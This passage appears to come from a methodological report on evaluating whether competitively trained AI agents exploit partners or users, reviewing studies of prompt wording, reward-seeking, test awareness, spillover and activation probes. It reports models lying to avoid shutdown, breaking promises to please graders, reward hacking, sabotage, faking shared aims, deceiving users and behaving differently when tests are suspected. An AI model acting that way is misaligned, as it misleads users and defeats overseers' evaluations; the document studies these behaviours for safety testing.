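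Studies of ability have found similar results. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between repeats explained only about 1% of the variation in reasoning scores, although about a quarter of the variation had no identifiable source. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, found that on reasoning tasks a model's score on a particular benchmark typically differed by 12 points from what its general level would predict, while the models' general levels differed by only about 6. But on language-understanding tasks, the differences in general level were larger than the benchmark-specific ones. A small pilot with several situations and several runs of each will show which pattern applies to the agent being tested.

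*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding more situations doesn't reduce errors from choices that stay fixed throughout a study, such as the scoring method. If a language model decides which claims count as unfair, the tester should repeat the scoring with a different model.

### What no cases in 300 trials can rule out

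Sometimes the agent exploits no one in any trial. If its true rate of exploitation is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 trials produce no cases, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

This bound covers only the kinds of situation the tester sampled. Agent A exploits its partner in 90% of matches where the partner can't retaliate, but it would not do so in any of 300 joint projects with a partner that can.

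The same thing happened in an experiment by Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*. A language model secretly picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answers a few yes-or-no questions about it. The experimenters then copy the conversation and ask about a different object in each copy. An honest model says yes in exactly one copy, and the experimenters count a model that says no in all of them as deceptive. They ran 300 games with each of three wordings:

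| Wording | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A "yes" to the right object loses the game | 0% | 1.28% | 0.32% |
| Losing the game leads to shutdown | 0% | 26.72% | 42.00% |

From the first row alone, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 1% on Qwen's rate, but one sentence about shutdown raised the rate to 42%.

The trigger for lying is less certain than the table suggests. In the paper's list of wordings, the sentence about shutdown replaces the one that defines losing, so two things changed between the second and third rows. Testing every combination of the two sentences, with each present or absent, would separate their effects. Replacing shutdown with a harmless consequence would show whether any mention of stakes has the same effect. GPT-4o never lied in 300 trials, but this is weaker evidence than it appears,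 because the games were reorderings of just ten lists, with random sampling turned off. If each list amounts to one trial, the 95% upper bound on GPT-4o's lying rate is about 26%. No partner lost anything in these games, so they can show what triggers lying but not what triggers exploitation.

### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

The most thorough study of wording in a game is *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos. Four models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against their own copies, with the same payoffs that Piche and colleagues used. The experimenters then changed the prompt in steps. They removed a statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium, presented the game as a neutral task, replaced every payoff x with 2x + 1, and finally renamed the options Circle and Square. These are the average rates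 at which the first player cooperated:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Neutral task | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled payoffs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Circle and Square | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Renaming the options was the only change that made much difference to the three larger models. The smallest model, by contrast, defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated every time in a neutral task with rescaled payoffs. A tester who used only the named game would have judged it the only exploitative model of the four.

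The steps change one feature after another instead of testing every combination. Nobody tried the labels Circle and Square in the named game, so we don't know whether the labels would matter as much there. Two features also weren't separated in a coordination game, where 11 of 12 pairings of different models settled mostly on the option that favoured the first player. That option was also listed first, so we can't tell which of the two caused the result.

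To check that the effect of the labels wasn't limited to one game, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and the options Circle and Square. Six were prisoner's dilemmas, and in those the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The neutral labels had removed a cue to cooperate, but the models didn't show any general skill at pursuing their own interests. Over all 48 games, Qwen 72B's play came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama 70B's in none. A comparison agent should therefore face the same neutral labels, or the tester may mistake confusion for exploitation.

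The researchers also applied a logit lens to three of the models, which estimates what answer a network would give if it stopped after a particular layer. In Llama 8B, Defect was favoured through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 0.95 before falling to 0.39 at the last layer. The larger models showed a similar late rise, but Llama 8B showed none when the options were Circle and Square. Fixing one component of Llama 8B's internal state at a single layer could move the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 0.93, so that component can control the choice.

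This is good evidence that the words set off a particular process in Llama 8B. It is weaker evidence about the models that cooperated, because the researchers intervened only on the one that didn't. When they repeated the search for the controlling component on fresh prompts, they found a different one, and fixing it had little effect. Their results also contradict their claim that the final lens readings put three models in the same order as their cooperation when reasoning step by step. Llama 70B had the highest reading for Cooperate, 0.82, yet it defected almost every time when it reasoned first. It had cooperated in every round when asked for an immediate answer, so whether the agent reasons before it acts is another feature to vary.

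### Neutral labels in 25 models

Some models still cooperate when the options have neutral labels. Affonso labeled the options in his games with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, and shuffled both the letters and their order. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 71.5% of the time, so its cooperation can't have depended on the word "cooperate". Affonso's models are newer than the four in the override study, which may explain the difference.

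That 71.5% and the 1.5% of GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, aren't strictly comparable. The nine most capable models met only scripted opponents, once per situation, while the other 16 also met one another. The agent and its co-player therefore varied together, which a crossed design exists to prevent. Splitting the results by the opponent's previous move removes much of the problem:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates in round 9 | Cooperates in round 10, the last |
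|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 Nano defects even after its opponent has cooperated, so its low average isn't just a response to opponents that defect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro behave alike in round 9 but completely differently in round 10, when the opponent can no longer respond. A test that stopped a round early, or didn't announce the last round, would not have shown this difference.

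Affonso also planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal, but did not do so at scale. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the stated purpose in a study of preferences. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the purpose affected the choices far more than rewording the prompt or changing the randomness of the output. The rate at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. With no stated purpose, all five models leaned further towards richer countries than they did on average across the other conditions. The tester should therefore treat a bare game prompt as one situation among many, not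 as the agent's natural state.

### Playing to the scorer or exploiting the partner

An agent that takes from its partner may do so because it thinks whoever scores the game wants it to. One way to check is to change what the model believes about the scorer before the test begins, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Apollo Research and OpenAI used this method to compare checkpoints of one model. Changing what the prompt says about the scorer is a poor way to check, because a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

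The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, written as though some claim about its grader were true. Teaching a single claim isn't enough, because a model that learns that graders like a certain style of code and starts to use it may have concluded that users like that style too. In an early trial, one model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain style, it adopted the style because it assumed that the leadership would support the law.

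The experimenters therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants behaviour f and the developers want the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the developers want f

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 between the two checkpoints.

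The same design could separate playing to the scorer from exploiting partners. One copy of the competitive agent would learn that the scorer rewards taking as much as possible and that the developers want fair shares, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both would then play the same game with the same partners. These invented rates of exploitation show what to look for:

| Kind of agent | Scorer wants taking, developers want fairness | Scorer wants fairness, developers want taking | Gap | Average |
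|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays to the scorer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Follows the developers | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.45 |
| Exploits regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fair regardless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The tester can't tell the last two agents apart from the gap alone, so they also need the average. The comparison agents must read the same documents, because reading them can change behaviour. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

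A gap of zero could also mean that the agent never absorbed the new beliefs or didn't recall them during the game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models could often state the planted facts when asked but still fail to use them in a task. The tester should therefore first try the documents on an agent trained to please its scorer. When Højmark and colleagues did this with three models, each trained to please a different party, the method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. Changes between two versions of a model are therefore more reliable than a single measurement, which is another reason to measure the comparison agents too. The method also needs an agent that learns from text, so it would not work on AlphaStar.

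### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that knows it is being tested may behave unusually well, which would hide the tendency the test is meant to reveal. It can also behave worse than usual. Llama 8B defected when told it was playing the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because the textbook answer is to defect.

Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which current models recognise that a prompt creates a conflict between the grader and the user. One model sides with the user because it expects graders to reward that, and GPT-5.5 treats the conflict as a test and writes the code the user wanted. They picked these examples by hand, so the transcripts don't show how often this happens. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

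Reading the agent's reasoning won't catch every case where it suspects a test. Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Planted beliefs are harder to recognise than a suspicious prompt. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting a planted belief, but they are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models.

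Awareness of being tested distorts the comparison most when the tested agent and its comparison agent differ in it. Suppose that both exploit in 60% of games when they think the game is real and in 10% when they suspect a test. If the competitive agent suspects a test half the time, its measured rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. If the comparison agent suspects one only a tenth of the time, its rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55. The competitive agent then appears to exploit much less, although the two treat real partners identically. Competitive training could easily produce such a difference, since an agent that has played thousands of scored games has had a lot of practice recognising them.

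It is better to keep every game, including those in which the agent mentions a test, and make the signs of a test another feature of the crossed design. An agent may wonder whether anyone is watching only when it is considering taking something, so discarding the games in which it mentions a test could remove the ones that matter most. The same division of ten tokens can appear as a numbered game with a table of payoffs, or as a budget that two assistants have to share during ordinary work. These versions differ in more than how much they look like tests, so the tester needs several of each kind. The tester should also ask every agent afterwards, in a separate copy of the conversation, what it thought the task was for.

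## Checking whether the behaviour spreads beyond games

A language model trained on thousands of bargaining games may later work as a shopping assistant, where the user doesn't expect an opponent. Few researchers have tested whether competitive training changes how a model behaves in that kind of job. More have tested whether the effects of other kinds of narrow training spread beyond the training task, with mixed results.

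### Turning ordinary tasks into tests

The tester needs tasks in which the model could harm somebody and the harm is measurable. Suppose a user asks for a phone plan. The comparison agent recommends one at $20 a month, and the competitive agent recommends one at $35 with nothing extra that the user needs. A user who follows the advice loses $15 a month, which is a co-player loss outside a game. Other tasks need other measures:

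| Conduct | Task | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend a product | Extra cost to a user who follows the advice |
| Shared work | Divide a budget with another assistant | How much of its own job the other assistant can still do |
| Honesty | Answer questions about a product with a known fault | How often the model reveals, hides or denies the fault |
| Treatment of users | Advise a cautious user and one who wants approval for a bad idea | How much more harmful encouragement the second user gets |

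Each task should have one version in which harming the user would help the model follow its instructions, such as to meet a sales target, and another in which it would serve no purpose. A model with best-response skill should harm the user only in the first version, while one with a disposition to take may do so in both. The comparison agents have to take the same tests.

### The spillover matrix

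In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured how inducing one trait in a language model changes its other traits, an effect they call spillover. The 24 traits included cooperation, spitefulness, power-seeking and caring about the user. They induced each trait in up to four ways: an instruction in the prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the model to imitate 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

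After each attempt, they tested the altered model on all 24 traits. The results for one method and one model fill a table with a row for each trait induced and a column for each trait measured. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the spillover from trait A to trait B is the standardised change in the score for B:

S(A → B) = (L_B after inducing A − L_B before)/σ_B

L_B is the average of log(q/(1 − q)) over the test questions for B, where q = (score + 0.5)/101. σ_B is the standard deviation of those values over the questions and all versions of the model. The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 adds 0.79 to L_B, while a rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40.

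Untrained traits changed about a quarter as much as the trained one, with a median ratio of 0.27 over 237 successful runs. If training raised a model's spitefulness by 2 units, its other traits would typically move by an average of about 0.5, some up and some down. The ratio ignores the direction of each change, so it also includes random error and general effects of training, and the part that depends on which trait was trained must be smaller.

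Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had different side effects. Spillover from fine-tuning one model correlated at 0.71 with spillover from fine-tuning the others, but only at 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning on the same model. Studying models that imitated bad examples is therefore a poor way to predict the effects of reinforcement learning against opponents. The amount of training may matter too, since traits that changed more produced more spillover. Each reinforcement-learning run here used at most 1,200 answers, far fewer than the number of games in most competitive training.

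Forecasting spillover can't yet replace measuring it. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the spillover from fine-tuning, its best forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35. The models' predictions about themselves had a lower correlation, 0.24.

### Subtracting drift

Some changes appeared whatever the training was for. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and they estimated it in two ways. One was the average spillover onto a trait from training on all the others. The other was the change after fine-tuning on neutral examples that targeted no trait. These are the largest effects they highlight in Qwen3.5-9B:

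| Trait | Average after training on other traits | After neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The drift moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid part of the training that had made it an assistant. A tester who saw only that a competitive agent had become less considerate could easily mistake this for an effect of competition.

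The tester corrects for drift by subtracting it from the measured spillover. For example, fine-tuning on examples of cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Subtracting the average change for other traits (0.56) leaves 0.28, while subtracting the neutral change (0.15) leaves 0.69. These results only illustrate the arithmetic, because the 0.84 is an average over three models and the drift figures come from one.

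The correction can reverse a conclusion. Cooperation training lowered the score for caring about the user by 0.52, but the average drift was −0.99. Subtracting the drift gives +0.47, which would mean that cooperation training lowered the score less than training does on average.

Neither estimate of drift is ideal. The average includes training on malicious traits, and spitefulness alone raised harmful compliance by 1.2, so subtracting the average may remove too much. Neutral training may change a model less than training with a clear target, so subtracting its effect may remove too little. For a competitive agent, the best correction is the change in the non-social twin:

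corrected spillover = S(competitive training → B) − S(non-social training → B)

Harmful compliance rose after the cooperation training in Hunter and colleagues' study, and the cooperative twin's training may have a similar effect. If it does, comparing the competitive agent with the twin will not reveal an equal rise in the competitive agent's compliance. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned on written examples and did not reward cooperation in games, so the twin may not have this problem. The tester should check by comparing the twin with the original model.

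### Training on bad answers

The best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behaviour more broadly is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether such training also makes models dishonest. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct, subtly wrong or badly wrong answers, then measured how often it deceived on a separate benchmark, where it had deceived 26.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

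| Subject of the answers | Correct | Subtly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Training on bad medical answers raised the rate by 7.6 points compared with the original model. The difference was 12.3 points when compared with training on good answers, because good answers had lowered the rate. Training on badly wrong code didn't change the rate. The effect also varied by model. A training set with just 1% bad medical answers cut an honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 8% in Llama.

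None of this training resembles play against opponents, because the models copied answers that others had written. Another experiment by the same team comes slightly closer, because an assistant learned from other parties' reactions, though it didn't compete with them. The assistant talked to simulated users and then trained on the conversations and the users' feedback. Its honesty fell markedly when 10% of the users were biased.

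### Training that rewards cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It resembles exploitation, except that the target is a grader and not a co-player. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) summarises the earlier research, then reports a result that suggests the opposite.

Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on toy conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games its score. The models then cheated at new and more realistic tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports some broader misbehaviour after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code that cheated on their tests.

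In an Anthropic study from November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share its developers' aims. Yudelson and Ivanov describe these effects as strong and consistent. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce them in open models and found inconsistent misalignment, with scores of about 4% to 12% in the best cases.

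Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of coding tasks that the models could cheat at, without planting any documents. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar settings, including a game of chess. But their scores stayed close to zero on all but one of the six tests of misalignment from Anthropic's study, and Kimi had already sometimes failed that one before training.

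Their best explanation is that the models learned various tricks and a mild tendency to use them. Often a model tried the first trick it came up with and then stopped. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours reward-seeking in general, although nearly all the tasks were about software and the training may have been too short. Both models did become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. The planted documents may have taught Anthropic's model to associate cheating with a malicious character, but nobody has tested this by comparing otherwise identical training runs with and without the documents.

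In all these studies, the grader was a fixed program or a set of written examples. An opponent that learns would stop old tricks from working and develop new weaknesses, which might make a general tendency to exploit more useful than a collection of tricks.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the message most of them preferred. In one version, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

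With this second method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's sales pitches beat the original model's in 55.9% of comparisons, and real people preferred them in 56.2%. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The percentage increases can be misleading, however, because some of the starting rates were very low. These figures are also for the second method:

| Model and type of harm | Before | After | Relative change | Messages affected per 1,024 |
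|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misleading sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | 23 to 27 |
| Qwen, election disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | 58 to 74 |
| Qwen, social media disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | 17 to 49 |
| Llama, social media disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | 80 to 57 |

The increase in misleading pitches is only about three in 1,024, but the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is too large to dismiss. When the experimenters described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading pitches still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. What a model learns from competition may therefore depend on who is judging.

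The model had no opponent to exploit in this competition, because it wrote both messages and neither responded to the other. El and Zou also tested each model only on new examples of the task it had trained for, which fills in only the diagonal of a three-by-three spillover matrix. Testing the sales model on news stories, and the other models on sales, would show whether the dishonesty spreads.

### Bargaining agents and hidden-role games

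Two studies trained language models by play against other agents and measured their honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, exchange messages and offers. A language model rated their honesty from 0 to 4. Training Qwen3-8B as a seller against a fixed buyer lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. With one training algorithm, the average price rose above what the product was worth to the buyer.

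The team also trained one model to play both roles against itself. When each side knew only its own limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the algorithm. The two sides also closed fewer deals, which in some conditions destroyed up to 14% of the value they could have shared. The trained model's messages stayed bland while its offers went past what the other side could accept, so a tester who reads only the messages could miss the harm. In ordinary work, the tester should also check which orders the assistant places and how it divides the budget.

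All these measurements come from bargaining, and the deceptive strategies that Ying and colleagues studied transferred only from one bidding contest to another. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) did test their model outside games. They trained Qwen3-4B on games such as Werewolves, in which a hidden team tries to avoid discovery. The model first imitated winning moves by stronger models, then learned by reinforcement from about 52,000 games against Gemma-3-27B, with a reward for winning.

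The test outside games consisted of 290 conversations in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partly lies | Lies outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps of reinforcement | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

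Reinforcement made outright lies less common and partial lies, such as evasions, more common. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. Similarly, in the games, members of the hidden team told fewer provable lies but more often accused players they knew to be innocent, and the other players couldn't check these accusations. A tester who counted only outright lies would have concluded that competition made the model more honest.

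This is the closest evidence so far that habits learned in competition can spread to ordinary tasks, but it isn't conclusive. The experiment had no non-social twin, so the shift could be drift. The trained model also failed to act on about 4% of its turns, up from 0.1%, and the test may have counted some of those silences as concealment. The test didn't measure what the users lost. The improvement after imitation may have another cause, because Hunter and colleagues found that a model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training examples, even when the examples target no trait.

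The hidden team's success did not carry over to new opponents. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never played, the hidden team won 37.5% of games both before and after reinforcement. Yet the same model had changed how it misled users. A poor result against new opponents is therefore no reason to skip the tests outside games.

### What can confine the effect

Emergent misalignment can depend on a trigger. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if a certain cue was present, it misbehaved in other areas only with that cue. Competitive training may create cues by accident, because every training prompt contains rules, scores and a named opponent. The tester should give each ordinary task twice, once in plain wording and once with some of those cues, such as a running score beside the conversation. If the harmful behaviour appears only in the second version, it has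 spread to new tasks but still depends on game cues.

Another way to confine the effect is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. The researchers who introduced it found that it reduces emergent misalignment. They suggest that bad behaviour is less surprising when the prompt requests it, so training changes the model's general character less. Inoculation prompting also worked in Anthropic's study of reward hacking.

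Many games may already contain a kind of inoculation, because their rules explicitly allow bluffing. El and Zou instead told their models to stay truthful, then trained them on whatever won. This theory suggests that the resulting behaviour is more likely to spread. Yudelson and Ivanov similarly forbade cheating in the prompt while rewarding it, but saw no broader misalignment. A direct test would train two agents on the same games, telling one that bluffing is part of the game and the other that it must be honest, and then compare how they treat users.

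The design of the training environment also matters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on ratings from simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful responses. They measured selective exploitation as

gap = harm score with vulnerable users − harm score with other users

Larger models had a smaller gap when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 between size and gap), but a larger one when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as the model's assigned role and how openly the prompt revealed the user's vulnerability. They measured all of this in the training environments, so it doesn't show how far the behaviour spreads, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from a small model applies to a larger one. Most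 existing safety benchmarks didn't predict the gap, so a good benchmark score before competitive training is little reassurance.

### Which studies used self-play?

None of these studies used league training, and only a few used self-play:

| Study | Training | Self-play? | Tested beyond the training task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, Hu and colleagues | Imitating bad answers | No | Yes |
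| Taylor and colleagues | Imitating examples of cheating | No | Yes |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, Yudelson and Ivanov | Reinforcement on tasks that allow cheating | No | Yes |
| El and Zou | Imitating messages that won an audience | No | No |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Reinforcement from users' ratings | No | No |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Reinforcement in bargaining | In one version | No |
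| He and colleagues | Reinforcement in hidden-role games | In one version | Yes, but with no results for the self-play version |

Self-play can also improve a model's conduct. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a model learned to resist harmful requests by playing against an attacker. The self-play studies of poker and tic-tac-toe tested their models on reasoning and teamwork, but not on how the models treated users.

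It is therefore an open question whether league or self-play training makes a language model exploit people outside games. A developer can't cite emergent misalignment as proof that it does, or the near-zero scores of Yudelson and Ivanov as proof that it doesn't, and would need to test the agent itself to support either claim.

The experiment by He and colleagues would be a good starting point. Their self-play model improved at the training games for 40 steps and broke down at around step 90, so researchers could run the honesty test on a copy from step 40, a cooperative twin and a non-social twin. They would need a larger test, because 290 conversations gave a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points on the fall in outright lies. Halving that margin would take about 1,160 conversations, and the experiment would still need several training seeds.

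## Reading and altering the agent's internal states

Two agents can pass the same behavioural tests for different reasons. One may share with a partner because it expects retaliation if it doesn't, and the other because it shares with everyone. If the tester has access to an agent's neural network, such differences may show up in its activations, the numbers the network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Testers usually read these with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from the activations. Probes are fairly good at showing what an agent knows about its opponents, but whether it is inclined to use that knowledge against a partner is much harder to read.

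### Building a probe

Suppose that some of the negotiator's partners believe whatever they hear and others check its claims. To find out whether the network represents which kind of partner it faces, the tester would:

1. Label each partner as trusting (1) or checking (0).
2. Run the frozen negotiator with many partners of both kinds, and record the activations of one layer just before each claim.
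3. Fit a probe to part of these data.
4. Test the probe on new partners, and then on new games.

The same steps work for an opponent's strategy or hidden card. For a yes-or-no variable, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each of them, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to bring p close to the labels. Researchers usually keep the probe this simple on purpose, because a more powerful one could work out the partner's type by itself from whatever record of the game the network stores.

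The tester should assign whole games to either the fitting data or the test data. If a game's moves are split between the two, the probe can score well just by identifying the game. A probe may also detect the agent's plans instead of its view of the partner. If the negotiator overclaims only with trusting partners, a probe for trusting partners may be detecting a decision to claim eight tokens. The tester can rule this out by using only rounds in which the negotiator made the same claim to both kinds of partner.

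Many papers report a probe's success as its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three trusting partners 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two checking partners 0.5 and 0.2. The trusting partner has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a trusting and a checking partner, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. Since only the order counts, a probe can have a high AUC in a new game even if all its scores there are far too high. A tester who kept the old cut-off would then flag almost every partner as trusting.

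### Controls

A high AUC doesn't show that competitive training taught the agent to model its opponents. Four controls help to rule out other explanations:

| Control | What it means if the control does as well as the probe |
|---|---|
| The same kind of predictor, given the raw observations | The variable is easy to read from the game itself |
| A probe fitted to shuffled labels | The test data have leaked into the fitting data |
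| A probe of an untrained network | The network's structure makes the variable readable, without any training |
| A probe of each comparison agent | Competitive training added nothing |

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the raw-observation control with an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The experimenters fitted small probes to the agent's internal states to predict where it would move and which way it would push each box. They then fitted baseline probes that received only the agent's current observation. In a game, the baseline probes need the whole history of observations, because an opponent's strategy usually shows only over several moves.

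If a layer has 4,000 activations and the tester has 1,000 games, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. A probe fitted to shuffled labels is a check on this, and its AUC on new games should be near 0.5. An untrained network is a useful control because its random layers also combine their inputs, which can make a variable easier to read by accident.

Separately trained networks encode information differently, so each comparison agent needs its own probe. The tester should run all the agents on the same recorded games. If each agent played its own games instead, one that got its partners to reveal more would have more information to represent, and the tester might mistake this for a better opponent model.

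An agent has general opponent modelling if a probe fitted with some opponents in one game still works, unchanged, with different opponents in a different game. The variable has to mean the same thing in both games. "Punishes unfair offers" would be suitable, but "holds the king" would not. If the probe fails in the new game, the tester can fit another one there to find out why:

| Old probe in the new game | Probe fitted in the new game | Likeliest explanation |
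|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The agent has a general opponent model |
| Fails | Works | The agent represents opponents differently in each game, or the old probe relied on surface cues |
| Fails | Fails | The agent has no opponent model in the new game that a linear probe can read |

### Capture the Flag, Dota 2 and rummy

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together at Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. They fitted linear probes for 200 facts about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an AUC of 0.91 on the resulting agent, compared with 0.70 on a baseline agent trained by self-play. The two agents also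 differed in skill and design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training opponents.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, studied an agent that learned the team game Dota 2 by self-play. They trained small networks to predict from the agent's memory which buildings each team would soon destroy, and found signs that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions about the agent's own team stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions about the enemy kept improving until the last, version 56,000.

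There are reasons to doubt that the agent spent most of its training learning to predict its enemies' actions. The prediction networks weren't linear, so they may have done some of the inference themselves. The 1,000 test games were also self-play games, in which both teams had learned the same way of playing. An agent could forecast such an enemy by working out what it would do in the enemy's place, which might not work against an unfamiliar opponent. Raiman and colleagues did look at matches against the human world champions, but only at selected moments.

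*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes similar predictors. The developers stopped most of them from affecting the agent's training, but let the one that predicted the winner affect it slightly. A probe that affects the agent's training can't show what the agent would have learned without it.

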